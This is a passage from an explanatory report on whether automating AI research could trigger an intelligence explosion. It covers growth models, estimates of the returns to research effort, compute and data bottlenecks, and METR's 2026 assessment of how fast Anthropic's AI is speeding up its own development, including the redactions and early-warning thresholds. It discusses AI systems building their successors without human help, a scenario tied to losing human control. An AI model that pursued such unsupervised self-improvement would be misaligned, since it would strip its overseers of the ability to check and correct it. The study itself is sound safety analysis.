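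Bostrom's ratio of optimisation power to recalcitrance fits the same equation. Once a machine does most of the work of improving itself, optimisation power is roughly proportional to A. If recalcitrance is constant, dA/dt is also proportional to A, and growth is exponential. Bostrom's reading of Moore's law implies that recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/A. Dividing A by 1/A gives A², so p is 2 and the model has a singularity. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to A instead, p is 0 and growth is linear. Bostrom and Thorstad disagree about recalcitrance, and therefore about the value of p.

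### Deriving the returns to research effort

Economists who study innovation split p into parts that they can estimate from data. Charles Jones proposed the standard equation in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

- A is the level of technology, which in AI research means the quality of the software.
- L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is their productivity.
- λ (lambda) measures how much it helps to add researchers at the same time. In Jones's model it is at most 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling their number speeds up progress by only 41%.
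- β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the percentage growth that the same researchers can achieve.

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate of technology, which is proportional to L^λ divided by A^β. With a fixed number of researchers, this rate falls as technology advances. Jones suggested that technology had kept growing exponentially because the population was growing too. For the growth rate to stay constant, L^λ must rise as fast as A^β, so if the number of researchers grows by 1 per cent a year, technology can grow by λ/β per cent a year.

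This ratio is the returns to research effort, r. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) explain it in terms of doublings. If doubling the research input doubles the output, r is 1, and if it quadruples the output, r is 2.

Full automation of AI research closes the loop, because the researchers are now AI systems. Suppose that more efficient software lets a developer run proportionally more of them on the same chips. If C is the amount of computing hardware, then L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

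dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

With C fixed, this is the general equation with p = 1 + λ − β. The power p is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when r = λ/β is above 1. A 1% improvement in software adds 1% to the workforce, and growth in the workforce can sustain r times as much growth in software.

Ord uses r for the whole power, 1 + λ − β. The two definitions of r agree on the threshold but can give quite different numbers. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, the ratio λ/β is 2 and the power is 1.25.

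In this derivation the AI researchers become more numerous but no more intelligent. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and says that a model of an actual intelligence explosion is still missing. He considers the result something of a lower bound, since the AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, also apply the equation to gains in capability. When training becomes more efficient, the same hardware can produce a more capable system. They assume the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to these gains, though they call this assumption "potentially questionable". The assumption would understate the acceleration if even a huge number of mediocre researchers could not replace one genius.

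### A tenfold pace in 17 months

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used this approach in 2025 to ask whether automated research would cause a software intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues work through an example with numbers. They average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. They assume full automation, with no bottlenecks from computing power or data. The calculation has five steps:

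1. The percentage growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β), or A^0.39. Each doubling of A multiplies this rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31.
2. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before.
3. For the pace of progress to increase tenfold, A must double about 8.5 times, which they round up to 9.
4. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements now take to double the efficiency of training. The next three take about 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months, and the ninth takes about half a month.
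5. The nine doublings together take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) months, or about 17 months.

At that point, developers would make as much progress in about five weeks as they now make in a year.

If the doublings went on forever, they would take about 19 months in total. The model therefore reaches the tenfold pace only about two months before it reaches infinity, much as in Solomonoff's forecast. Chan and colleagues accept that the equation fails in this limit, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited. They also note that economists have tested such equations on growth of a few per cent a year. By comparison, a quantity that doubles every 4.5 months grows more than sixfold in a year.

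The λ value of 1.40 is surprising because it means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas Jones's λ cannot exceed 1. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be 0.99 and progress would slow down. However, the data may determine the ratio λ/β better than either number alone, in which case a lower λ would go with a lower β. The table repeats the calculation for three pairs of values that give the same r.

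| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to a tenfold pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 82% | 23 months |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 1.39 | 91% | 44 months |

Whether progress accelerates depends on r, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. So an estimate of r alone is not enough to predict how long an explosion would take.

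The example also starts from today's pace, although full automation would greatly enlarge the workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens for the equivalent of one researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI's daily output would match the work of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies now employ thousands.

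With a λ of 1.40, a thousandfold increase in the workforce overnight would make progress almost 16,000 times as fast. This isn't credible, because all those researchers would have to share the same chips for their experiments. The equation may work for small changes in the workforce and still fail badly for a change this large.

### Faster than exponential without a singularity

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, growth that is faster than exponential always ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this is only a consequence of using a power of A. He replaces the power with f(A), which can be any function that stays positive. A small rise dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity is

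∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

If this integral is finite, the model has a singularity. Otherwise, A stays finite at every date, however fast it grows.

For example, when f(A) = A log A, growth is faster than exponential but the integral is infinite. The solution is A₀^(e^t), a double exponential. If A starts at 10, it reaches about 520 after one unit of time, 24 million after two, and 1.2 × 10²⁰ after three.

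This kind of growth could occur if A is the number of AI researchers and each one contributes in proportion to the logarithm of A, because they benefit a little from each other's work. Ord later discovered that Kurzweil had preferred the same equation in a 2003 discussion with Vinge and Moravec. Kurzweil found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

Only a narrow range of functions gives this result, and a slight increase in the difficulty of research could easily move growth outside that range. But the range becomes much wider when the model includes the time each improvement takes.

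### The time each generation takes

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous. In practice, a developer builds a system, uses it to help build the next one, and gets the benefit only when the new system is ready. Ord compares this to the feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound gets louder about every tenth of a second, while each step in AI may take months or years.

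Let Aₙ be the capability after n turns of the loop. Then

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

Each turn adds a finite amount, so A is still finite after any number of turns, no matter how fast f grows. If f(A) = A², the continuous equation has a singularity, but the step-by-step version grows only double-exponentially.

To turn numbers of turns into dates, Ord adds the generation time Tₙ, which is how long the nth turn takes. If no turn can be shorter than some minimum, only a finite number fit into any period, and a singularity is impossible. He proves the following theorem, in which ΔAₙ is the gain from the nth turn:

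A has a singularity if and only if ΣTₙ is finite and ΣΔAₙ is infinite.

Here Σ means the sum over all turns. The generation times must have a finite total, which Ord calls the Zeno condition because it lets infinitely many steps fit into a finite time. The gains must have no finite total, which is the boundlessness condition. Both conditions are necessary for A to pass every level by a definite date. If the generation times have no finite total, only a finite number of gains can happen by any date, and if the gains have a finite total, A never rises above a fixed level. Together the conditions are also sufficient, because infinitely many turns then finish by a definite date and take A past every level.

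Strong growth cannot make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. In one of Ord's examples, the nth turn takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. If A starts at 1, it is 2 after the first turn, then 8, then 2,048, and after the fourth turn it has 620 digits. There is no singularity, because the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., is infinite. In another example, the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds 1/n to A. This process reaches a singularity at about time 100. But just after time 2, when A in the first example has 620 digits, A in the second has grown by only about 2.

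A mathematical singularity is therefore a poor guide to how fast progress would be over any particular period. Ord warns that even a fixed speedup could be dangerous. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

Generation time also affects the 17-month example. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more, though developers can improve a model after its main training. If the AI workforce improved only once every three months, with the same λ and β, progress would reach ten times its present pace after about 27 months instead of 17, and the infinity at 19 months would disappear.

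### From acceleration to a plateau

Generation times can probably fall a long way, but Ord thinks it very unlikely that they can approach zero. Some improvement loops take decades, such as developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology. Developing better methods for a model's main training takes months. An AI system can redesign its scaffold, the software through which it uses tools, in seconds. But the fastest loops change only a small part of the system, and would probably run out of improvements if everything else stayed the same. Eth and Davidson considered AI systems that keep shortening their successors' training, but the training time would still reach a minimum.

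If there is a minimum generation time and each generation improves A by the same percentage, Ord expects growth to go through four phases:

1. People do the research, and A grows exponentially at the human pace.
2. AI does more and more of the work and the generation time falls, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. The generation time nears its minimum, and growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate.
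4. A approaches a ceiling, and growth slows to a plateau.

For instance, if each generation is 50% better than the last and takes a year, A grows by half each year. If the generation time falls to a month, A grows about 130-fold a year. If each generation added a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, growth in the third phase would be linear.

Several limits could cause the plateau. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments and could not predict chaotic systems. Ord also points to the solar system's limited energy and matter, and a civilisation could expand beyond it only slowly. Silicon chips and neural networks may have much lower limits. Training data might lack information about some skills, or flaws in the first self-improving system might stop the process early. The lowest limit would take effect first, so an explosion could end far short of the greatest possible intelligence,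 and different explosions could end at different levels.

Ord adds a ceiling by subtracting a damping term g(A) from the growth rate f(A), so that growth stops at the level where the two are equal. Early measurements would give little information about the height of this plateau, because the damping is close to zero at first. Chan and colleagues make the same point by noting that r, which measures returns to research effort, must eventually fall below 1.

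Early measurements cannot settle whether a singularity will occur either, because that depends on f(A) over its whole range. Ord describes a measure of intelligence that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. Under the standard equation, this would look like an approach to infinity, but if the pattern continued, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date. He treats a measured return above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion. He also wants to know how quickly and how far generation times can fall, and suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report them.

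## Whether the feedback loop can sustain itself

In the growth equations, the outcome depends on a few numbers, above all r, the returns to research effort. Researchers have estimated r from the history of software. More recently, AI companies and outside evaluators have tried to measure how much AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors.

### Estimates of the returns to research

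In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues studied industries from agriculture to semiconductors and found that steady growth took more and more research effort. They found that the effort behind Moore's law had risen eighteenfold, a result Thorstad used against Bostrom.

But ideas can get harder to find while r stays well above 1. Over 43 years, the research effort behind Moore's law rose eighteenfold, or about four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. That gives an r of about 5. This didn't lead to runaway progress in chips, because people did the research and their number grew only as fast as companies hired them.

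For software, the estimates are much closer to 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, compares its own estimate with those of Ho and Whitfill, Erdil and colleagues (2024), Eth and Davidson (2025), and Davidson and Houlden (2025).

| Estimate | Type of software | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
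| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas | – | 1–4 |

Only Ho and Whitfill's range for language models lies entirely above 1, and only just.

These figures could be too high or too low, because r compares two growth rates that nobody has measured well. One estimate is that the efficiency of pretraining, the main stage of training a language model, triples every year. If the research input is the number of staff at OpenAI, which grew about 2.3-fold a year, r is 1.3. But researchers also need chips for experiments, and if the input is the world's AI computing capacity, which has grown about 3.3-fold a year, r is 0.9. Pretraining is also only part of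 the process. Anson Ho estimated in 2026 that efficiency across the whole process improves tenfold a year, which would put r at 2.8 with staff as the input and 1.9 with computing capacity.

Another possible bias comes from how researchers measure software progress. They usually take the improvement in AI systems, subtract what growth in the computing power used for training explains, and credit the rest to better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) checked this by retraining older designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. A factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on the size of the training run, and only about 2.6 came from everything else.

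Much of what looks like software progress may have depended on ever larger training runs. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) illustrate the danger with an extreme case where better algorithms help only if developers have enough training compute to use them. If the hardware stopped growing, capability would level off however good the algorithms became. This limit matters most for a software intelligence explosion.

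### Experiments, data and tasks that resist automation

Even a good estimate of r might not hold in an intelligence explosion, because it would describe a period in which researchers, chips and data all grew together. In an explosion, the number of researchers would grow faster than the supply of chips and data.

The most obvious constraint is the computing power needed for experiments. In 2024, OpenAI spent about 90% of its research computing power on experiments and the rest on the final training of its models, according to an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI, a research institute. If a company had a thousand times as many AI researchers on the same chips, each would have a thousandth as much computing power for experiments. They might make up for this by choosing experiments better, testing ideas on small models or finding mistakes before a run starts, or they might spend most of their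 time waiting to run experiments.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated how readily AI companies substitute staff and computing power for each other, based on how their use of each responded to changes in relative cost. If companies can substitute easily, a shortage of chips should slow research only a little, but if the two work only in fixed proportions, extra researchers are useless without extra chips. Their estimates ranged from easy substitution to fixed proportions.

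The question is hard to settle partly because researchers don't know whether bigger models need bigger experiments. If an idea has to be tried at close to full scale, a useful experiment takes more computing power with every generation of models, and a fixed stock of chips can run fewer experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could give research teams random amounts of staff time and computing power and compare their progress. This would be expensive, so they also propose using AI labour in place of people, or asking managers what they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

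Data could be another limit. Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Filtering out bad training text, for example, gives a one-time gain. Data for later stages of training may be easier to expand, since AI systems could help design practice tasks for their successors. Ho and colleagues have argued instead that most algorithmic progress lets models get more out of the same data, in which case a shortage would matter much less.

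AI also helps with some parts of research more than others, so the bottlenecks Thorstad described could make any acceleration temporary. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where a program can check results quickly, such as in making existing software run faster. Some of this work offers limited gains, because code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can't become more than twice as fast. New model designs take longer to check, and long training runs add to the delay.

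In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) model machines taking over tasks to study how much the speed of automation matters. They also treat AI research as part of a wider network in which better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which lead to better AI. The effects of these loops add up, so several loops that are each too weak to sustain acceleration alone can sustain it together. The economic loops would ease the shortage of chips, but they take longer because they depend on earning revenue and building factories and data centres.

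### A threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues combine these effects into a condition that outsiders could in principle check. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI systems can keep speeding up progress without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and training compute. This can happen without full automation, and may not happen even with it if the returns are too low.

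Their condition multiplies three quantities:

- the returns to research effort, r;
- the percentage rise in research effort when AI capability rises by 1%;
- the percentage rise in capability when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%.

If the product is above 1, each round of improvement more than pays for the next.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They take r to be 1, so that doubling the research input doubles algorithmic efficiency. In the past, doubling the computing power behind a model has raised its score by about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling efficiency does the same. For the feedback loop to sustain itself, a 4.5-point gain must at least double research effort again, which requires an increase of roughly 15% per point.

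Nobody has measured how much each added point of capability raises productivity, so the figure is a rough estimate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in February 2025, when studies had not yet shown that AI made software engineers faster at all. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which by this estimate is below the threshold for the loop to sustain itself.

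This verdict is sensitive to the choice of r, as the same calculation with other published values shows.

| Value of r | Source | Rise in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | Erdil and colleagues, chess | 19% |
| 1.00 | Cunningham and colleagues | 15% |
| 1.26 | Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 12% |
| 1.89 | Ho and Whitfill, language models | 8% |

With Ho and Whitfill's value for language models, 9% would be just enough. But 9% is almost certainly too high. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the fourfold gain is real, and point out that human work is only one input to research. If salaries make up a third of the cost, as one estimate of spending on model training suggests, and computing power the rest, then making people four times as productive multiplies total research effort by only about 1.6. That is 3% per point, well below every threshold in the table.

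The economic loops, which run through revenue, chips and data, could fill some of the gap. At 9% per point, the software loop has about 0.6 of the strength it needs to sustain itself, so the economic loops would have to supply the other 0.4. At 3%, they would have to supply 0.8.

A two-year average also hides the trend. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

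### Efficiency and capability as separate conditions

Most estimates of r assume that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one, which Tadepalli finds implausible. This assumption implies, for example, that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

His model therefore divides AI research into tasks. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research output a unit of computing power yields on them. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks, and the supply of AI labour doesn't grow. This is why the lower of the two returns has to exceed 1 for the feedback loop to sustain itself.

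The estimated return for efficiency is the ratio of efficiency growth to growth in research input. Tadepalli pools four studies and finds that efficiency improves about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grows about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07. If research input triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the same calculation gives 0.84.

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a list of all AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses the time horizon, the length of task in skilled-human working time that an AI system completes half the time. His estimate has four steps:

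1. Since 2023, the time horizon of the best models has doubled every 131 days.
2. Better software accounts for about 46% of this growth, and more computing power for the rest.
3. The spread of task lengths implies that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work.
4. Comparing the resulting rate of automation with the growth in research staff, and allowing for how well one task can substitute for another, gives a return of 3.45.

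The third step is the least secure. It assumes that a model can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it, but a researcher may need only a few minutes to make a judgement that no model can match. The task lengths come from 96 tests that evaluators use on AI models, and the mix of work in an AI company may be quite different.

Tadepalli then drew each input at random from its plausible range 200,000 times. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. He warns against reading this figure as the probability of a software intelligence explosion, since the ranges only reflect the spread of published evidence. A more robust result is that efficiency was the lower return in 80% of the draws. None of the draws in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

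Published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of more than ten. One study of falling prices for running AI models estimates that efficiency improves about 3.2-fold a year, while the scale-independent part of training progress identified by Gundlach and colleagues is only about 9% a year. AI companies could narrow this range considerably by publishing how much computing power their recent models used.

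The model leaves out experimental computing power, which could make an explosion less likely than 49%. It also treats better-than-human judgement about which ideas to pursue only as an efficiency gain, and assumes AI never does every task, so it may miss some routes to an explosion. The model concerns the long run if recent trends continue, while Cunningham and colleagues examine how strong the loop has been so far, so the loop could be too weak now and still become strong enough later.

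### METR's study of Anthropic

The public data behind these models leave out the systems that AI companies use internally. In 2026, Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, look at some of its internal data. METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

METR's work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. It accepted no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

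METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains that the estimate includes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic had earlier reported a factor of 1.7 without the newest data.

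The result depends heavily on the method of analysis. Other reasonable choices gave METR anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two explanations for why the figure for all developers is lower. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, making its later progress look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

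METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. It is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR is very uncertain about the 80% figure.

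In informal polls, Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. Those who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR regards the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same factor. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and wording, and noted that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

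The two results are easier to reconcile than they look. If human work is a third of the research input, as in the earlier example, making people 12 times as productive multiplies total effort by about 2.3. That is close to METR's figure, though this could be a coincidence.

The poll would matter more for the threshold. If productivity really doubled between the two models and people did all the research, the gain would exceed 15% per index point as long as the models were less than about 4.5 points apart. If human work is a third of the input, the models would have to be less than about 1.5 points apart for the gain to exceed 15%. Better evidence on this one comparison, such as a trial that gave some teams the newer model and others the older one, would help more than a general survey in judging whether the loop can sustain itself.

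### What the redactions hide

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and METR writes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to disclose when they depended on redacted evidence, so readers know that evidence is missing but cannot check it.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would help others go faster. That concern is reasonable if the details would let others reproduce the speedup. But with the details redacted, the public has to rely on the judgement of a small team. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly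 rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that the team disagreed internally about how to read the evidence.

METR compared its findings with Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The public version put the speedup of research at less than a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version also gave a central estimate just below 2 but said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

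The difference between "less than 2" and 1.97 matters because Anthropic has set itself thresholds for how much AI may accelerate its research before it must take further steps. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had in July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

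### A faster pace and a self-sustaining one

A doubled pace doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself. Anthropic's progress could have settled at a new, steady rate or could still be speeding up, and comparing two periods can't distinguish these cases. Self-sustaining acceleration also requires progress to keep speeding up with other inputs fixed. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but training compute kept growing, and the public evidence doesn't separate the effect of better AI from the effect of running much more of it.

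OpenAI's figures show how large this second effect could be. In July 2026 it reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. A company can make such a jump only while the share is small. If the share rose from 0.2% to 20%, for instance, another 100-fold increase would be impossible, and further growth would depend on new chips or more efficient models.

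METR also looked for limits that might stop progress within the next 12 months and found no significant ones in algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments. It has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Its index may exaggerate real progress, since it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate may instead understate future progress if AI takes over more of the research.

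### How much research AI does on its own

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. This shift would affect the feedback loop because an assistant makes each person more productive, but only as far as there are people to supervise it. A system that can do research alone adds to the workforce every time a company runs another copy.

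Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright of Anthropic tried to measure how far AI had automated the company's research and development. As Tadepalli describes, they sorted the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how automated it was. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of this work, under human supervision. Benjamin Todd projected from the company's data that Claude would lead research there by mid-2027 and might come close to full automation by the end of that year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi cites this as one of several signs that recursive self-improvement without humans could be near.

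The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is about as easy to automate as the work AI has already taken over. Companies will start with whatever models do best, so the rest is probably harder. Anthropic also published only the overall shares, not the tasks or their ratings, so outsiders can't tell whether Claude leads the most important decisions or a large amount of routine engineering.

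Other evidence on this point is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a test of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview beat Anthropic's researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. Anthropic's engineers also merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although more code isn't necessarily more progress. Models generally outperform people who have had 8 to 40 hours to work on optimisation problems, but they do poorly at complex debugging.

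Open-ended research is a harder test, because the system has no score to show whether it is on the right track. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents handled the engineering by themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, but they show that an agent can run experiments competently and still fail to produce research that experts in the subject accept.

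### The case for a temporary boost

Sceptics can accept that AI has sped up research and still argue that the boost will run out. Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty make this argument with a model in which research is like picking apples. AI can reach apples up to a certain height, and because AI labour is plentiful, it soon picks all the apples within its reach. Progress jumps, then slows to the rate at which people can pick the rest, until a better AI can reach higher.

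On this view, a measurement taken during the harvest would greatly overstate the long-run effect. METR's study covers only about one year of faster progress, so it can't rule this out. But the boost would last if each harvest produced a model with a much longer reach, and METR found no strong diminishing returns in Anthropic's data. The argument depends on how much further the next model can reach, which is the same unknown as the gain in research effort per index point.

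A related objection is that AI may accelerate only on tasks with clear right answers. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which make AI useful in the wider economy. The feedback loop requires only the narrow ones, so AI could become superb at programming, mathematics and benchmark problems while improving at its usual pace on messier work. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on its own real research tasks as flat. His reading is consistent with METR's finding, because that finding concerns well-specified tasks at a different company.

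A narrow acceleration might still broaden. Systems that search for better benchmark scores could discover, for instance, how to learn a new job from a few examples, and that method would also work on tasks without clear answers. Nobody knows how likely such a discovery is. Without it, even the narrow loop could stall, because it needs research judgement, which is hard to test.

Money and politics could also slow the loop. Cunningham and colleagues note that past algorithmic progress has relied on growing computing power, and that the economy may not grow fast enough to keep paying for it. Local opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. These limits would slow an explosion that depends on new hardware more than a software intelligence explosion, unless the scale-dependence that Gundlach and colleagues found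 turns out to be general.

### What forecasters expected

Forecasts of the loop's strength have varied widely. In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) for the probability that the growth of effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The experts' median answer was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028.

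METR's results surprised some people who follow the subject closely. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Both figures are below METR's confidence interval for Anthropic, though they are within the range METR obtained from different methods of analysis.

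## Where human ability lies on the scale of machine ability

The growth equations describe how fast machines might improve, but not where human ability falls on the scale. If the human range covers only a small part of the scale, even modest progress would soon take machines from below the average person's ability to above the best person's. If the range is wide, machines could take decades to cross it.

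### The village idiot and Einstein

Yudkowsky argued in *My Childhood Role Model*, on the website Read the Sequences, that human intelligence spans a narrow range. He writes that in everyday life people picture intelligence as a line from the village idiot to Einstein. He draws a longer line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end and the line continuing far to the right. He places the two humans close together because they have the same brain parts with perhaps a few minor genetic differences, while a chimpanzee's brain differs from both much more. He also thinks evolution left plenty of room for improvement, since a person has trillions of synapses but needs full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper.

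The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

Bostrom used the same comparison in *Superintelligence*. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of the book, summarizes Bostrom's view that the difference between the village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than that between Einstein and a superintelligence. Bostrom also writes, in a sentence quoted on organism.earth, that on a less parochial view a dumb person and a clever person have "nearly indistinguishable minds". His comparison with superintelligence is hard to dispute, because a superintelligence by definition far exceeds the best humans. But it leaves open whether anyone can build one, and how long machines would take to get from the village idiot's level to Einstein's.

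The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio doubted that intelligence can rise so far above Einstein's. In a remark that Brundage quotes, he suggested that AI research might one day hit a wall of exponentially growing complexity, and that human intelligence may face the same wall. This could explain why whales and elephants are not superintelligent, even though their brains are bigger than ours. He offered this only as an informed guess.

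However much room there is, the similarity of human brains does not show that AI will cross the human range quickly. *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Grace, 2015) illustrates this with a yard full of rocket cars that look almost the same, though some reach hundreds of miles per hour and others barely crawl. The slowest may be a rocket car with a broken fuel tank, which a mechanic could fix in an afternoon because the car already contains nearly all the design work of a fast one. A home-made car that is nearly as fast as the slowest one lacks that design work, so its builder may not catch up with the rest soon. If harmful mutations cause much of the variation in human intelligence, a less able brain is similarly a damaged copy of a good design. A dead person's brain also closely resembles a living one, but AI did not progress rapidly through the human range after surpassing the abilities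 of the dead.

Grace's argument removes a reason to expect machines to cross the human range quickly, but gives no reason to expect them to cross it slowly. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* reports some evidence that people differ widely in performance. A 1957 study found that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam mathematics competition, a third of entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. But these figures describe what people achieve, which may have little to do with how hard it is to build machines that perform at each level. The best evidence of that difficulty is how long engineers have taken to build them.

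### How long machines took to cross the human range

AI Impacts (2020), a research group, has compiled several such histories.

| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 |
| English draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 |
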